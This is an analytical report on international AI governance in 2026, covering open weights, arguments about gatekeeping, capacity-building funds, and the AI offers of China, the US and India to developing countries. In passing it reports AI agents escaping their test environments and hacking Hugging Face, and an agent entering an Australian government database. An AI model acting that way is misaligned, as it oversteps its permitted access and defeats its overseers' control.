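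How governments should treat open weights therefore depends on what the model can do. A model that summarises medical notes and translates farming advice adds little to what criminals already have, and withholding it would mostly hurt honest users. But releasing a model that could take over poorly defended computer networks would give every attacker permanent access to that ability. Somebody has to decide which models are too dangerous to release openly, and a decision to release one is very hard to reverse.

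The lag between closed and open models also limits what controls on closed models can achieve. If the lag remains a matter of months, an ability that Anthropic restricts in April may be available to download by the following year, unless open-weight developers choose to hold it back. Poorer countries and their attackers would then both get the ability late. The delay would give those countries time to repair their systems, but this would help only if they had the people and money to do it.

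### The gatekeeping argument

Dar's warning was a few sentences long, but one can expand it into an argument with five premises:

1. A few companies and governments decide who may use the most capable models.
2. They will sometimes refuse access and give safety or security as the reason.
3. A refusal costs poorer countries more than rich ones, because they have fewer substitutes.
4. The loss puts poorer countries further behind in a way they cannot soon make up.
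5. Countries that bear the risks of a technology should share in decisions about it.

If all five are true, controls set by a few countries will widen the gap between rich and poor countries, and the other countries have good reason to reject them.

There is strong evidence that control of the most capable models is concentrated and that its holders will use it. American companies and officials have already restricted models on these grounds. Between April and the summer of 2026, Anthropic chose who could have Mythos Preview, Washington forced the withdrawal of two models, and OpenAI limited another at Washington's request.

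Poorer countries plausibly lose more when they are refused access, though no one has measured this. They have less money for a second supplier and fewer engineers to move a service from one model to another. But a country that makes little use of frontier models loses little when they become unavailable for three weeks. For now, the heaviest losses from a short withdrawal probably fall on rich countries and on the most advanced firms in middle-income ones, because they use these models most.

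The claim that controls do lasting damage to poorer countries has the weakest support. Users waited about two months for general access to a model of the Mythos class and 19 days for the two withdrawn models to return. Either delay would have made little difference to a rural clinic that lacks reliable electricity, digital records and trained staff. These shortages hold back most poor countries far more than the lack of the latest model does.

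That could change. Companies can keep using a model themselves while they withhold it from customers, and AI already does a growing share of the research that goes into the next model. A two-month delay could then put outsiders further behind with each new model. A longer restriction, or one that singled out particular nationalities, would also do much more harm than anything that happened in 2026. Dar warned about what would follow if a few set the pace and held others back, and the record so far does not refute that warning.

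People can bear risks from AI developed in other countries, but evidence alone cannot settle whether they should share in decisions about those risks. An agent from an American company entered an Australian government database, although Australians had no control over how that company tested its agents. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the Panel's co-chair, warned the Security Council that AI operating outside human control is a danger no state can contain alone.

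The effect on poorer countries also depends on what "pacing" means. If every developer has to slow down, countries that are behind get more time to catch up. If the leaders only stop selling their best models abroad and keep using them at home, the gap grows. Governments and companies can describe both policies as caution, so a poorer country needs to know which one it is being asked to support.

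### The reply: poorer countries have more to lose from misuse

Supporters of controls can answer that poorer countries also need the controls most. Criminals can use a capable model against people anywhere, but a poor country typically has fewer security specialists to stop an attack and less money to restore its systems afterwards. A family that loses its savings in a mobile-money scam may have no insurer or bank willing to refund the money. Keeping dangerous abilities away from criminals for a few more months should therefore benefit people in poorer countries more than people in richer ones.

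The UN's scientific panel leans this way, and The Elders, a group of former national leaders, say that AI's harms often fall disproportionately on the most vulnerable. Neither judgement is a measurement, and The Elders' is only an assertion. The best-known incidents of 2026 affected Hugging Face and the Australian government, not a poor country. But a ministry with no security team may never learn that someone has broken into its systems, so the lack of reported cases in poor countries is weak evidence that they are safe.

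The reply also depends on the controls working. A restriction on one company's model protects nobody from attackers who have an equally capable one, whether they steal it, download it or rent it from a company with looser rules. At best, it gives defenders a head start of some months. A bank in Copenhagen can use that time to repair its software, but a bank in Kampala with two technicians may be almost as exposed afterwards as before, especially if nobody has given it the tools that the chosen organisations received.

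Even if controls work, that does not justify leaving them to a few decision-makers. A government can believe that criminals should not have a model like Mythos and still object when an American company or official decides alone which hospitals and banks may use it. This was roughly Pakistan's position. The evidence that poorer countries are vulnerable supports having some controls, but the experience of 2026 also supports giving those countries a say in them, advance warning before access is withdrawn, and a way for legitimate defenders to apply for access.

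Nigeria and Argentina would find this less persuasive because they doubt the need for precaution. Their strongest point is that delay also harms people. If a model helps nurses catch dangerous infections earlier, more patients die each month it is unavailable, and no incident report will record those deaths. Regulators should weigh such losses for each restriction, but the point is weaker against a narrow filter on hacking requests, because nurses could still use the model to catch infections.

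### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain intends to take up the question through the G20, whose presidency it holds in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham told the General Assembly in September that he would seek a single set of global principles and standards, according to Jahangir and Hendrix. On 30 November he named the plan the Manchester Compact and called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The Compact covers human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, according to the UK Prime Minister's Office announcement, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (2026).

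These overlap heavily with the Finnish and Norwegian appeal, which Britain did not sign at launch. Britain has since moved closer to Norway, one of the appeal's sponsors. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, promises deeper cooperation on AI security and international governance, among other subjects.

The G20 has one great advantage: its members include both the United States and China. India, Brazil, Indonesia, Mexico, Argentina, Türkiye, South Africa and the African Union also belong. The group could negotiate seriously about frontier models because it includes the governments that can restrict them and several that fear being denied access.

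But Pakistan, Bangladesh and Barbados are not G20 members, and Nigeria, Kenya and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would be represented only through the African Union. A compact that the G20 wrote and offered to everyone else would fail Mottley's test, even if its contents were good. Britain could invite non-members to help draft it, or take a draft to the UN's next Global Dialogue in May 2027, while governments can still change the wording.

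Even within the G20, agreement on "a single set" of standards will be hard. India insists on national choice, Argentina dislikes early regulation, and the United States has already objected to anything that resembles global governance. Britain may get further with common methods for testing models and reporting incidents than with common limits on what developers may release.

Access also needs a clearer place in the plan. Of the four subjects, only beneficial use would naturally cover it. Some governments have begun to link access with safety. In the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published on 10 November, they affirm a shared interest in advanced AI that is "safe, secure, useful, and widely available to all". That phrase would not have helped anyone on 12 June. A company in Nairobi would benefit considerably more from a promise of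 notice before a withdrawal, published reasons and a date for review.

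## Who pays for AI capacity building, and how far does the money go?

Governments, development banks and companies have announced tens of billions of dollars for AI in developing countries, but there is little public evidence that much of it has arrived. In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres set a $3 billion target for a Global Fund for AI. By early December, no government, company or foundation seems to have publicly pledged anything to it. Training courses are the clearest result so far. Very little of the announced money is clearly meant for safety testing or regulation.

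### Why private investors stay away

Guterres set out the problem in July 2025, in the report on financing that governments had requested in the Global Digital Compact. The UN Secretary-General sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity and considers what kind of money each can realistically attract:

| Tier | Typical situation | Likely sources of money |
|---|---|---|
| 0: "AI nascent" | Unreliable power and internet, little usable data, usually no AI strategy | The country's own revenue, aid and philanthropy |
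| 1: "AI experimenters" | Often a strategy, basic computers in universities or ministries, first trials in health, farming and schools | The same as tier 0 |
| 2: "AI ready" | A national data centre or computing cluster, some start-ups, stronger university courses | Development banks, philanthropy and public-private partnerships |
| 3: "AI-enabled" | Wide use of AI, stable energy, a skilled workforce | The same mix as tier 2, on a larger scale |
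| 4: "AI developers" | Companies and laboratories that train large models and do leading research | Private shares and loans |

He expects the lowest tiers to consist mostly of the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Investors avoid these countries because the risk-adjusted return, meaning the expected return after allowing for possible losses, is too low. For example, a small data centre might make a 20% profit if it succeeded, but have a one-in-four chance of losing the whole investment because of power cuts and a lack of paying customers. Investors would get back an average of $90 for every $100 they put in, so they would do better to lend safely to a rich government.

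Some of the most useful projects would earn little even in a stable country. Speech recordings in a local language can help a clinic, a bank and a farming service, but whoever pays for them can't easily charge all three. A regulator's testing team has nothing to sell, so private investors would probably neglect safety work even if the country grew richer.

The African Development Bank warned in November 2026 that Africa was getting only limited benefits from the global boom in AI and computing investment (Whitehead, *Africa Is Missing Out on the Global AI Investment Boom, AfDB Warns*, 2026).

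### The minimum for the least-equipped countries

The Secretary-General proposes a "minimum irreducible" AI capacity for tier 0 countries. It consists of enough skills, computing power, data and reusable models to try out AI in public services, plus a national strategy and links to other countries. A national AI centre would manage shared equipment, assess each sector's needs and run training. The country would own a small amount of computing power and rent the rest over the internet.

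With this package, a health ministry could try a system before buying it, and officials could join talks on standards with some technical knowledge of their own. The Secretary-General expects the package to be similar in size in most countries at first, but does not specify how many staff or chips it needs.

Many countries would be starting with very little. In 2024, 84% of least developed countries had no national AI strategy, and many others had a strategy but no clear plan for carrying it out.

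Some countries could also miss out because of where they are. An African summit in 2025 resolved to create a $60 billion AI fund. The UN Secretary-General calculates that even if the fund covered all 54 African countries, recent announcements might still miss 48 vulnerable states elsewhere, including ten of the least developed. That is more than half of the 92 states the UN counts as vulnerable because they are least developed, landlocked or small islands.

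### How the Global Fund for AI would work

The fund would pool voluntary contributions and give grants mainly to tier 0 countries. With $1 billion to $3 billion, it would aim to move a first group of them to tier 1 in two to four years. It could close once it had met its goals.

A steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipient representatives would guide the fund's decisions. Independent technical panels would assess proposals, and an advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say. The fund would publish its contributions and decisions.

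The fund could also pay grants in stages, as countries reach agreed milestones. The Secretary-General takes this idea from the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002. The method rewards results, but the easiest milestones to check may be the least useful. A government can publish a strategy and train 500 officials on schedule without getting better at spotting an unsafe medical AI system. For safety, a better milestone would be a published test of an AI system that the government already uses.

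#### What each country would get

If the fund were divided equally among the 92 vulnerable states, each would receive about $11 million to $33 million, or $2.7 million to $8.2 million a year over four years.

A national AI centre that employed 50 people at an average cost of $40,000 a year would spend $8 million on salaries over four years. The smaller grant would leave $3 million for computers, data and training, and the larger one $25 million. Either grant could support a useful centre, but it would cover little of the cost of the reliable electricity and internet connections that tier 0 countries also lack. If the fund started with only 40 countries, each could receive $25 million to $75 million.

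The time limit may be a bigger problem than the amount. In the fifth year the centre would still need $2 million for salaries. The Secretary-General expects countries that reach tier 1 to qualify more easily for development finance, but much of that finance comes as loans, which are better suited to a data centre that can charge its users than to a team of safety testers.

### Where $3 billion could come from

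At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres used the top of the range, $3 billion, and described it as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). This is true of any company with annual revenue above $300 billion.

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together that is as much as $740 billion, or $3 billion about every day and a half. The companies could afford the fund, but they expect their data centres to earn money, while a grant to a ministry in Malawi would bring them little or no direct return.

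The Secretary-General suggests that a group of large technology platforms could donate 0.01% to 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions". Raising $3 billion would require $30 trillion of transactions at the lower rate or $6 trillion at the higher one. Over four years, that is $7.5 trillion or $1.5 trillion a year.

A contribution based only on AI sales would probably not raise enough at the lower rate of 0.01%. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco and Adan, 2026) cites a projection that the AI market will reach $4.8 trillion by 2033. Even if every seller in that market took part, the contribution would raise only $480 million a year at 0.01%, compared with $2.4 billion at 0.05%. The platforms would have to include sales from other business, such as online shopping or advertising, or agree to the higher rate.

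The Secretary-General's main precedent is a charge on airline tickets that supports Unitaid, a global health agency. It has raised more than $2.5 billion since 2006, or roughly $130 million a year. At that pace, the AI fund would need about 23 years to reach $3 billion. France and several other countries made the airline charge compulsory, but a technology company could refuse to join the AI scheme and leave its competitors to pay.

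Creditors could also cancel part of a country's debt if its government agreed to spend the same amount on AI. This would help a government that was repaying its debts, since it could spend the money on AI instead, but one that had already stopped paying would have to find new money.

### What has arrived since February 2026

The best recent opportunity for pledges was a summit on AI safety that the UN and the government of Barbados hosted in Bridgetown on 23 November 2026. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) reports that UN officials had expected pledges. The summit ended with a call for governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South, but Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) mentions no sums.

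*UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a report by the UN's news service that appears on allAfrica, still described the fund that day as a proposal by Guterres. A donor may have made a private promise, or a small one that attracted no attention. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and the fund will then depend on whether his successor keeps asking for money.

#### The African initiatives

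The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched their AI 10 Billion Initiative in Nairobi in February 2026. They hope to mobilise up to $10 billion by 2035 and create up to 40 million jobs, according to eTrade for all, a partnership that promotes online trade. Development banks generally count loans and private investment as money mobilised, so $10 billion mobilised is worth much less to a poor government than $10 billion in grants.

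The jobs target also looks very optimistic. It works out to $250 per job, which could be realistic only if the initiative led to a lot of other investment or if most of the jobs came from wider economic growth.

In October, a UNDP delegation spent three days at the African Development Bank's headquarters in Abidjan to move the AI 10 Billion initiative "from launch to delivery" (UNDP, 2026). Work is due to start in five countries, according to Whitehead's *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (2026). Eight months is not a long delay for a programme that runs until 2035, but it means there are no results to judge yet.

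The bank and UNDP's AI Hub have already started a smaller project. In September they joined Google and the training company Apolitical to launch free AI courses for African public officials, according to allAfrica's *African Development Bank Group and Partners Launch Free Ai Training* (2026). The courses should help officials use AI in their work, but testing AI systems takes different skills.

There seems to be no public record of payments from the $60 billion African fund. If it were full and split equally among the 54 countries, each would get $1.1 billion, dozens of times what the UN fund could offer. But the Secretary-General warned in 2025 that many funding announcements were preliminary and that several had no clear source of money.

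In November 2026 Akinwumi Adesina, a former president of the African Development Bank, proposed another $10 billion fund as part of a wider $50 billion plan, according to Whitehead's *Adesina Proposes $10bn Fund* (2026). Separate funds may reach different donors, but each needs its own staff and application process. A ministry with three AI specialists could lose much of their time to funding applications.

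#### The network of training centres

The Global Network of Centres for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building takes a cheaper approach, in which members share their existing courses and expertise. Saudi Arabia and Kenya were the first to call for the network, which the UN supports. By February 2026, 14 countries had nominated institutions. Six are in Africa (Ethiopia, Guinea, Kenya, Rwanda, Senegal and South Africa) and five in Asia (China, India, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Vietnam). The others are Brazil, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago.

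Each centre fills in an "offer sheet" that lists the services it can provide, according to Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity* (2026). Members have agreed on a framework for cooperation, and six centres met for a workshop in Dakar. They are preparing a guide for countries that want to set up their first centre.

The most impressive figures come from a course that a Saudi member of the network runs for women. About 6,000 people from 86 countries finished it in a year, or 21% of the 29,000 who had registered. The reported completion rate of 89% must therefore refer to a smaller group, perhaps those who had started the lessons. The course takes 26 hours and leads to an introductory Microsoft certificate. These are real results at low cost, but the course is part of the Saudi centre's own programme, and the network may not have caused any of them.

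| Channel | What its backers announced | What the public record shows by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Global Fund for AI | A $3 billion target | No pledges found |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | Up to $10 billion by 2035 | Preparations for a start in five countries |
| African AI fund of 2025 | $60 billion | No payments found |
| Network of centres | Shared training and expertise | 14 countries, a framework and lists of services |

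The table leaves out help between governments, such as China's training pledges. It may also miss small grants, because no organisation publishes a full record of what donors have paid. The Secretary-General proposed a coordination platform where funders could compare plans and measure results in the same way. The platform would cost far less than the fund and would help governments tell new grants from renamed old ones.

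### Which routes to capacity have worked?

Small sums go further if countries do not try to build the most powerful models. In its November 2026 brief on capacity, the UN's scientific panel said countries can use existing systems, run or adapt openly available models, or build their own, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026).

The evidence of benefits is strongest for AI designed for specific tasks. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a UN summary, reports documented benefits from such systems in health and farming. The Panel considers the effect of frontier models on whole economies still uncertain. It also finds that countries can adapt language models at modest cost if they combine an open model with rented computing power and carefully chosen local data.

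The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* similarly finds that adopting and adapting AI costs far less than building it from scratch. But it warns that today's favourable conditions may not last. If companies stopped releasing capable open models, for example, adopting and adapting AI would become much less attractive.

An extra dollar seems best spent on data. The Panel found that data and the rules for managing it have the highest reuse value but attract the least investment. Good recordings of Hausa speech can train a clinic's telephone service this year and a better model in five years, when today's chips will be out of date. Native speakers can also use local data to build safety tests, so the same spending can serve both of the UN's aims.

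Rethink Priorities' *Enabling AI for Good* supports this view but is otherwise more cautious. The research group examined 23 ways to overcome barriers to useful AI in poorer countries. It rated only eight "Likely Promising" and had medium to high confidence in just one of those. The two that scored highest both dealt with the shortage of local training data.

That is a reason not to spend $3 billion quickly. Successful projects show what is possible, but donors also need to know how many similar projects failed. The Secretary-General himself worries about having too many trials that never become services. A fund could reduce the risk by paying for several small projects first, publishing the failures and expanding the ones that worked.

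Shared computing may be one of the more promising ways to save money. Participants in Bridgetown proposed regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that run most AI, to give each country access to a basic amount of computing power. A small island may need a hundred chips for only a few weeks a year, so buying them would waste money. The countries would still have to agree on who pays, whose work comes first and which laws protect the data. Speakers in Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI* also stress that chips alone would not be enough.

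### How much of the money pays for safety?

Nobody seems to have published how much of this money goes to testing and regulation. The Secretary-General's minimum package would help officials write laws and guidelines, and he wants countries to experiment with AI safely. But he does not set aside an amount for testers, inspectors or teams that respond to incidents.

Even after the fund had spent its money, it might be hard to find out how much went to safety. He proposes that the fund's financial reports give only overall spending, so an outsider would have to work out the share for safety from individual grant decisions, if these contained enough detail.

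A basic testing service would be inexpensive. A team of ten would cost $500,000 a year, assuming $50,000 per person including equipment. Putting a team in each of the 92 vulnerable states would cost $184 million over four years, or about 6% of a $3 billion fund and 18% of a $1 billion one. These teams could check how a chatbot answers in local languages or whether a medical system works on local patients. They could not evaluate the most dangerous abilities of a frontier model without much more expertise and the developer's help.

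Incident response also needs money. Before the Bridgetown summit, Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, said that high-income countries had 500 incident response teams while low-income countries had six, Global Issues reports. Money for computers could make this gap more dangerous, because a ministry that puts more services online gives attackers more targets.

Some existing courses cover regulation. Germany's development agency teaches officials to assess the effects of algorithms and write rules for buying AI. The Secretary-General reports that more than 87% of its graduates "have implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". The figure probably counts graduates whose governments implemented a strategy, since no official can do so alone, and it does not show whether any of those governments tested an AI system.

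A donor could easily pay for an AI office that never stops an unsafe product. Even in rich countries, having an institution is not enough. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 83% of OECD countries have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before use.

Countries may soon need more of this money. In Bridgetown, Guterres asked governments to develop, within a year, a common framework for managing AI risks, including shared approaches to testing and independent oversight of advanced models. He also wanted support to help every country put these measures into practice. Without that support, the poorest countries could adopt the framework but, as with earlier rules, would be unable to apply it.

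### Should contributions be voluntary?

Voluntary funds are vulnerable to changes in donors' budgets. The Global Fund, the health fund Guterres uses as a model, secured $11 billion of the $18 billion it wanted for 2026–28 at its latest funding summit, according to Think Global Health's *The United States Maintains Its Global Fund Commitment*. Euronews (2026) reported that contributions from the European Commission and EU countries had fallen from €4.3 billion in the previous period to just over €3 billion. After such a cut, a government can postpone buying computers, but testers who lose their salaries may leave for good.

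On the other hand, $11 billion over three years is nearly $3.7 billion a year, more than Guterres wants for the whole AI fund. Donors will give voluntarily on this scale when they believe in the results. Health donors can count the patients treated, and supporters of the AI fund will need evidence that is nearly as convincing.

Governments can also make their pledges legally binding, as some did for 10 to 20 years to pay for vaccines. The World Bank then sold bonds backed by those pledges, so Gavi, an international vaccine alliance, could spend the money immediately. This nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years. The Secretary-General suggests similar bonds for AI. They would protect a programme from a change of government in a donor country, but they are a poor way to buy chips, which will be obsolete long before the donors finish paying.

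A second worry is that companies could gain influence through what they give. The Secretary-General suggests that companies might provide services at cost, or below the market price, in return for access to new markets and talent. A cloud company that gives a ministry two years of free computing could gain a customer for ten years. If it also paid for the ministry's safety testers, it would be funding the people who judge its products. A common fund would weaken that link because a committee would choose the grants instead of the company. For now, companies make their offers outside any such fund.

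The South Centre wants governments to mandate training, technical help, and the sharing of AI knowledge and technology. Compulsory payments would stop companies and countries from leaving the bill to others, and the ozone treaty's fund is a precedent. But most of the companies that could pay are American, and the United States opposed even a scientific panel with no power to make rules. Supporters of voluntary funding can fairly say that a compulsory scheme might take years to negotiate, while willing donors could start now. Their case is weaker because no donor has publicly done so since February.

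## What do China, the United States and India offer developing countries?

No donor has publicly pledged money to the Global Fund for AI, but China, the United States and India each offer developing countries something. Chinese companies release capable models that anyone can download, and China's government offers some training and a seat in a new international organisation. The United States offers the strongest commercial systems and some money for projects that secure its supply chains. India mainly offers a meeting place and its experience of using AI cheaply in public services. Each offer comes with a view of how governments should treat AI.

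### China's new organisation

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier had proposed a year earlier. Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, who later warned the Security Council about gatekeeping, was one of the signatories, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Eight more countries signed by the end of the month. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, lists all 37:

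| Region | Signed on 16 July | Signed later in July |
|---|---|---|
| Asia (including Russia) | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Cameroon, Congo (Brazzaville), Ethiopia, Kenya, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Togo, Sudan, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
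| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

Eleven of these were among the UN's least developed countries when they signed. None of that group signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal on frontier models two months later.

WAICO does not legally exist until three countries ratify the agreement. China was the first to do so, in November, when WAICO had 38 founding members, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

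#### What the agreement says

Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, goes through the agreement article by article. The agreement covers only civilian AI. Its four purposes are to make human-centred AI available to all, to expand cooperation in a non-discriminatory environment, to narrow the AI divide, and to deal with risks together while promoting "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI". Members are also supposed to align their governance rules and technical standards, cooperate on capacity building and encourage open-source AI.

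WAICO's safety clause is about as vague as the UN's two resolutions of 2024. None of its stated purposes or functions requires developers to test their models or assigns anyone to check the results. However, Magliveras thinks WAICO could later adopt binding principles without another treaty, which neither of the UN's new AI bodies can do.

A council of all WAICO's members will make decisions, by consensus if possible. Otherwise, a decision needs the votes of two thirds of the members present and voting, and two thirds of all members must attend. With 38 members, 26 would have to attend, and 18 of them could then carry a vote. This would give developing countries a much stronger formal position than they have in the committee that writes ISO's AI standards. But Magliveras points out that WAICO could start work with only three members, two of which would be enough for a meeting. If few others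 ratify, it could be little more than an arrangement between China and one or two partners.

Members will pay annual contributions on a scale taken from the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has ten classes of contributor and another for its least developed members. WAICO can also earn revenue from its projects. It can accept money from other governments, companies and individuals if the council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's purposes. A Chinese AI company could therefore help fund the body that trains foreign officials, depending on how strictly the council applies that condition. As Magliveras describes it, the financing article covers how WAICO raises money and does not entitle any member to a grant.

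#### What China has promised

China itself made the more specific promises. In his Shanghai speech on 17 July, published as *Full text*, President Xi (2026) promised developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars over five years. He said China would also set up AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and give 30 countries access to an AI weather-warning system.

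The training is modest, at 1,000 places a year, or fewer than eight per country if about 130 developing countries share them equally. The Saudi online course for women had six times as many graduates in a single year. A few weeks in China may teach an official much more than 26 hours online, but Xi did not say what the courses would cover or whether any would include safety testing. The weather system could help more people if the countries can get its warnings to villages in time.

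Xi also wanted laws, monitoring and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and he opposed "overstretching the national security concept", apparently a criticism of American export controls. He was concerned about losing control of AI but demanded that safety not become a reason to withhold it, which is close to what Pakistan told the Security Council in September.

Outside experts mostly doubt that WAICO will achieve much soon. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a private meeting of specialists in July. Speakers there called WAICO more an exercise in optics than a clear commitment, and said that it had no Western members and few African ones. The complaint about African membership is unfair, since ten of the 29 original signatories were African. More usefully, the specialists observed that China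 has so far built capacity abroad more by releasing open models than through diplomacy.

Those models may also spread Chinese standards. In *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (CEIAS, 2026), Veronika Blablová suggests that norms may spread through models and infrastructure instead of documents. A ministry that builds its services on a Chinese model may also adopt the developer's manuals, tests and security advice because they are at hand. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a free-expression group, worries that China's idea of national sovereignty over the internet could come with them. He argues that this idea leaves governments free to control information without regard to human rights law. That freedom may appeal to some WAICO member governments but not to their citizens.

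### American systems and partners

In July 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries where they want to sell them. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The order's stated aims include making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

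A complete package would suit a health ministry with money but few engineers, because someone else would make the parts work together. But the ministry might later struggle to replace one part without replacing the rest. The packages must also comply with American export controls, so a buyer could lose access after the purchase.

#### Pax Silica

The United States also leads Pax Silica, a group of countries that cooperate on the supply of minerals, energy, chips and AI infrastructure. Its seven founders, all rich countries, signed a non-binding declaration in December 2025, and the declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF (2026), an American think tank. India joined in February 2026, and ten more countries joined around a summit in Washington in June. Five of those ten are in Latin America (Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador and Panama) and one is Kazakhstan,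 but none is African.

At the same summit, 35 countries signed a separate statement on AI. *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs) expresses a wish for an approach that promotes "entrepreneurship and innovation". *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (MLex, 2026) describes the statement as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Signatories could still require safety tests, but a small country might hesitate to impose them on American companies if its officials had just signed a text that favours light regulation.

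Panama has the clearest deal. Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, told the news agency IANS about a $50 million aid package to help the country introduce an AI logistics platform, according to Prokerala's *AI security* (2026). That is more than each vulnerable country would get if the proposed Global Fund for AI were split equally. The platform is meant to verify where chips, minerals and AI equipment come from and move them through Panama's ports faster. If it works, other Pax Silica members may get it too.

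Panama's ports should benefit, as should American officials who want to know where advanced chips go. Helberg's other examples were a manufacturing curriculum developed with Stanford University and an economic security zone in the Philippines. All three projects serve the supply chain that the United States wants to secure. A poor country without a canal, minerals or factories to bargain with may be offered little.

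Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* defends the group but reports complaints that it is unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in whom it admits, since Canada and Mexico are outside it. Tanner and colleagues heard several specialists ask what Pax Silica had to offer without a public plan. They also reported that, even as partners of the United States, many signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep their access to American frontier models after the US government's restrictions in June.

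#### Why Washington opposes central governance

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. He made a similar argument to the Security Council in September. American officials fear that an international authority would hold back useful technology and interfere in a contest that will affect the country's wealth and security.

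Some developing countries, such as Argentina, also dislike early regulation. A central regulator could also be slow, and the countries with the most lawyers might have the most influence over its rules. But the United States does coordinate AI policy with other governments when it leads the group and can choose the members. In the UN General Assembly, every country has one vote, and the United States heavily lost the vote there on the scientific panel. It therefore seems to object at least partly because of who would be in control.

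The American approach also leaves a gap in safety. If no international body has authority over frontier models, a country that imports them has to rely on the developer and the US government. The US government can test models before release, but it has no duty to test them in Swahili or to publish the results.

### India and the change in the AI summits

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the first in its series to take place in the global South, as UN News' *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund* (2026) notes. Britain, South Korea and France had hosted the earlier ones. The summits' titles and texts show how the emphasis changed:

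| Summit | Main emphasis | Support for the main text |
|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley, November 2023 | Severe risks from frontier models | 28 countries and the EU |
| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Ten countries and the EU |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | Inclusive and sustainable AI | About 60 countries and organisations, without the US or UK |
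| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | Access, development and human welfare | 88 countries and organisations, including the US and China |

Governments in New Delhi began from an Indian principle of welfare and happiness for all, whereas at Bletchley they had warned that frontier models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The New Delhi Declaration's seven themes include access to AI resources, skills, science, economic growth, and secure and trusted AI.

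The declaration refers to a voluntary charter for spreading basic AI resources more widely. It also refers to a shared collection of testing tools, benchmarks and good practice for AI safety, which any country can adapt. Such a collection could save a small testing team a lot of work. But the declaration sets no limit on what developers may release, doesn't require them to test anything, and provides no money for the chips or staff needed to meet the charter's aims.

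AI companies made separate voluntary commitments at the summit to share anonymised information about how people use AI and to strengthen tests in more languages and local contexts. If the companies keep the second commitment and publish the results, it could matter more to a Hausa or Odia speaker than anything governments agreed at Bletchley.

#### Did safety lose ground?

Critics can make a strong case that it did. The Bletchley meeting had a clear subject, and it encouraged governments to set up safety institutes. By 2026, safety was one of seven themes, even though the models had become far more capable. Five months after the New Delhi meeting, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments and hacked Hugging Face. Covering jobs, science, farming and skills in the same meeting leaves less time to discuss how to prevent a repeat.

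The reply is that the earlier agenda reflected the priorities of the countries that built the models and feared them most. A government whose clinics have no AI may see missing out on the technology as the greater danger. In submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue, governments also ranked capacity building first, which supports this reading. The New Delhi Declaration also had far more supporters than the Bletchley Declaration.

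This reply explains why the agenda changed, but it is less convincing as a defence of the result. Support widened partly because the commitments were weaker for everyone, and a text that both Washington and Beijing could endorse was unlikely to restrain either. Bletchley was also not a purely Western meeting, since China, India, Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda all backed its declaration. Developing countries wanted more than safety, but some were willing to discuss it from the start.

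The change was also less permanent than it seemed in February. The summer's incidents put safety back on the agenda, and in November Barbados, a developing country, hosted a UN summit on AI safety. The two emphases might have helped each other more if New Delhi had combined them, for example by offering testing staff along with access to models.

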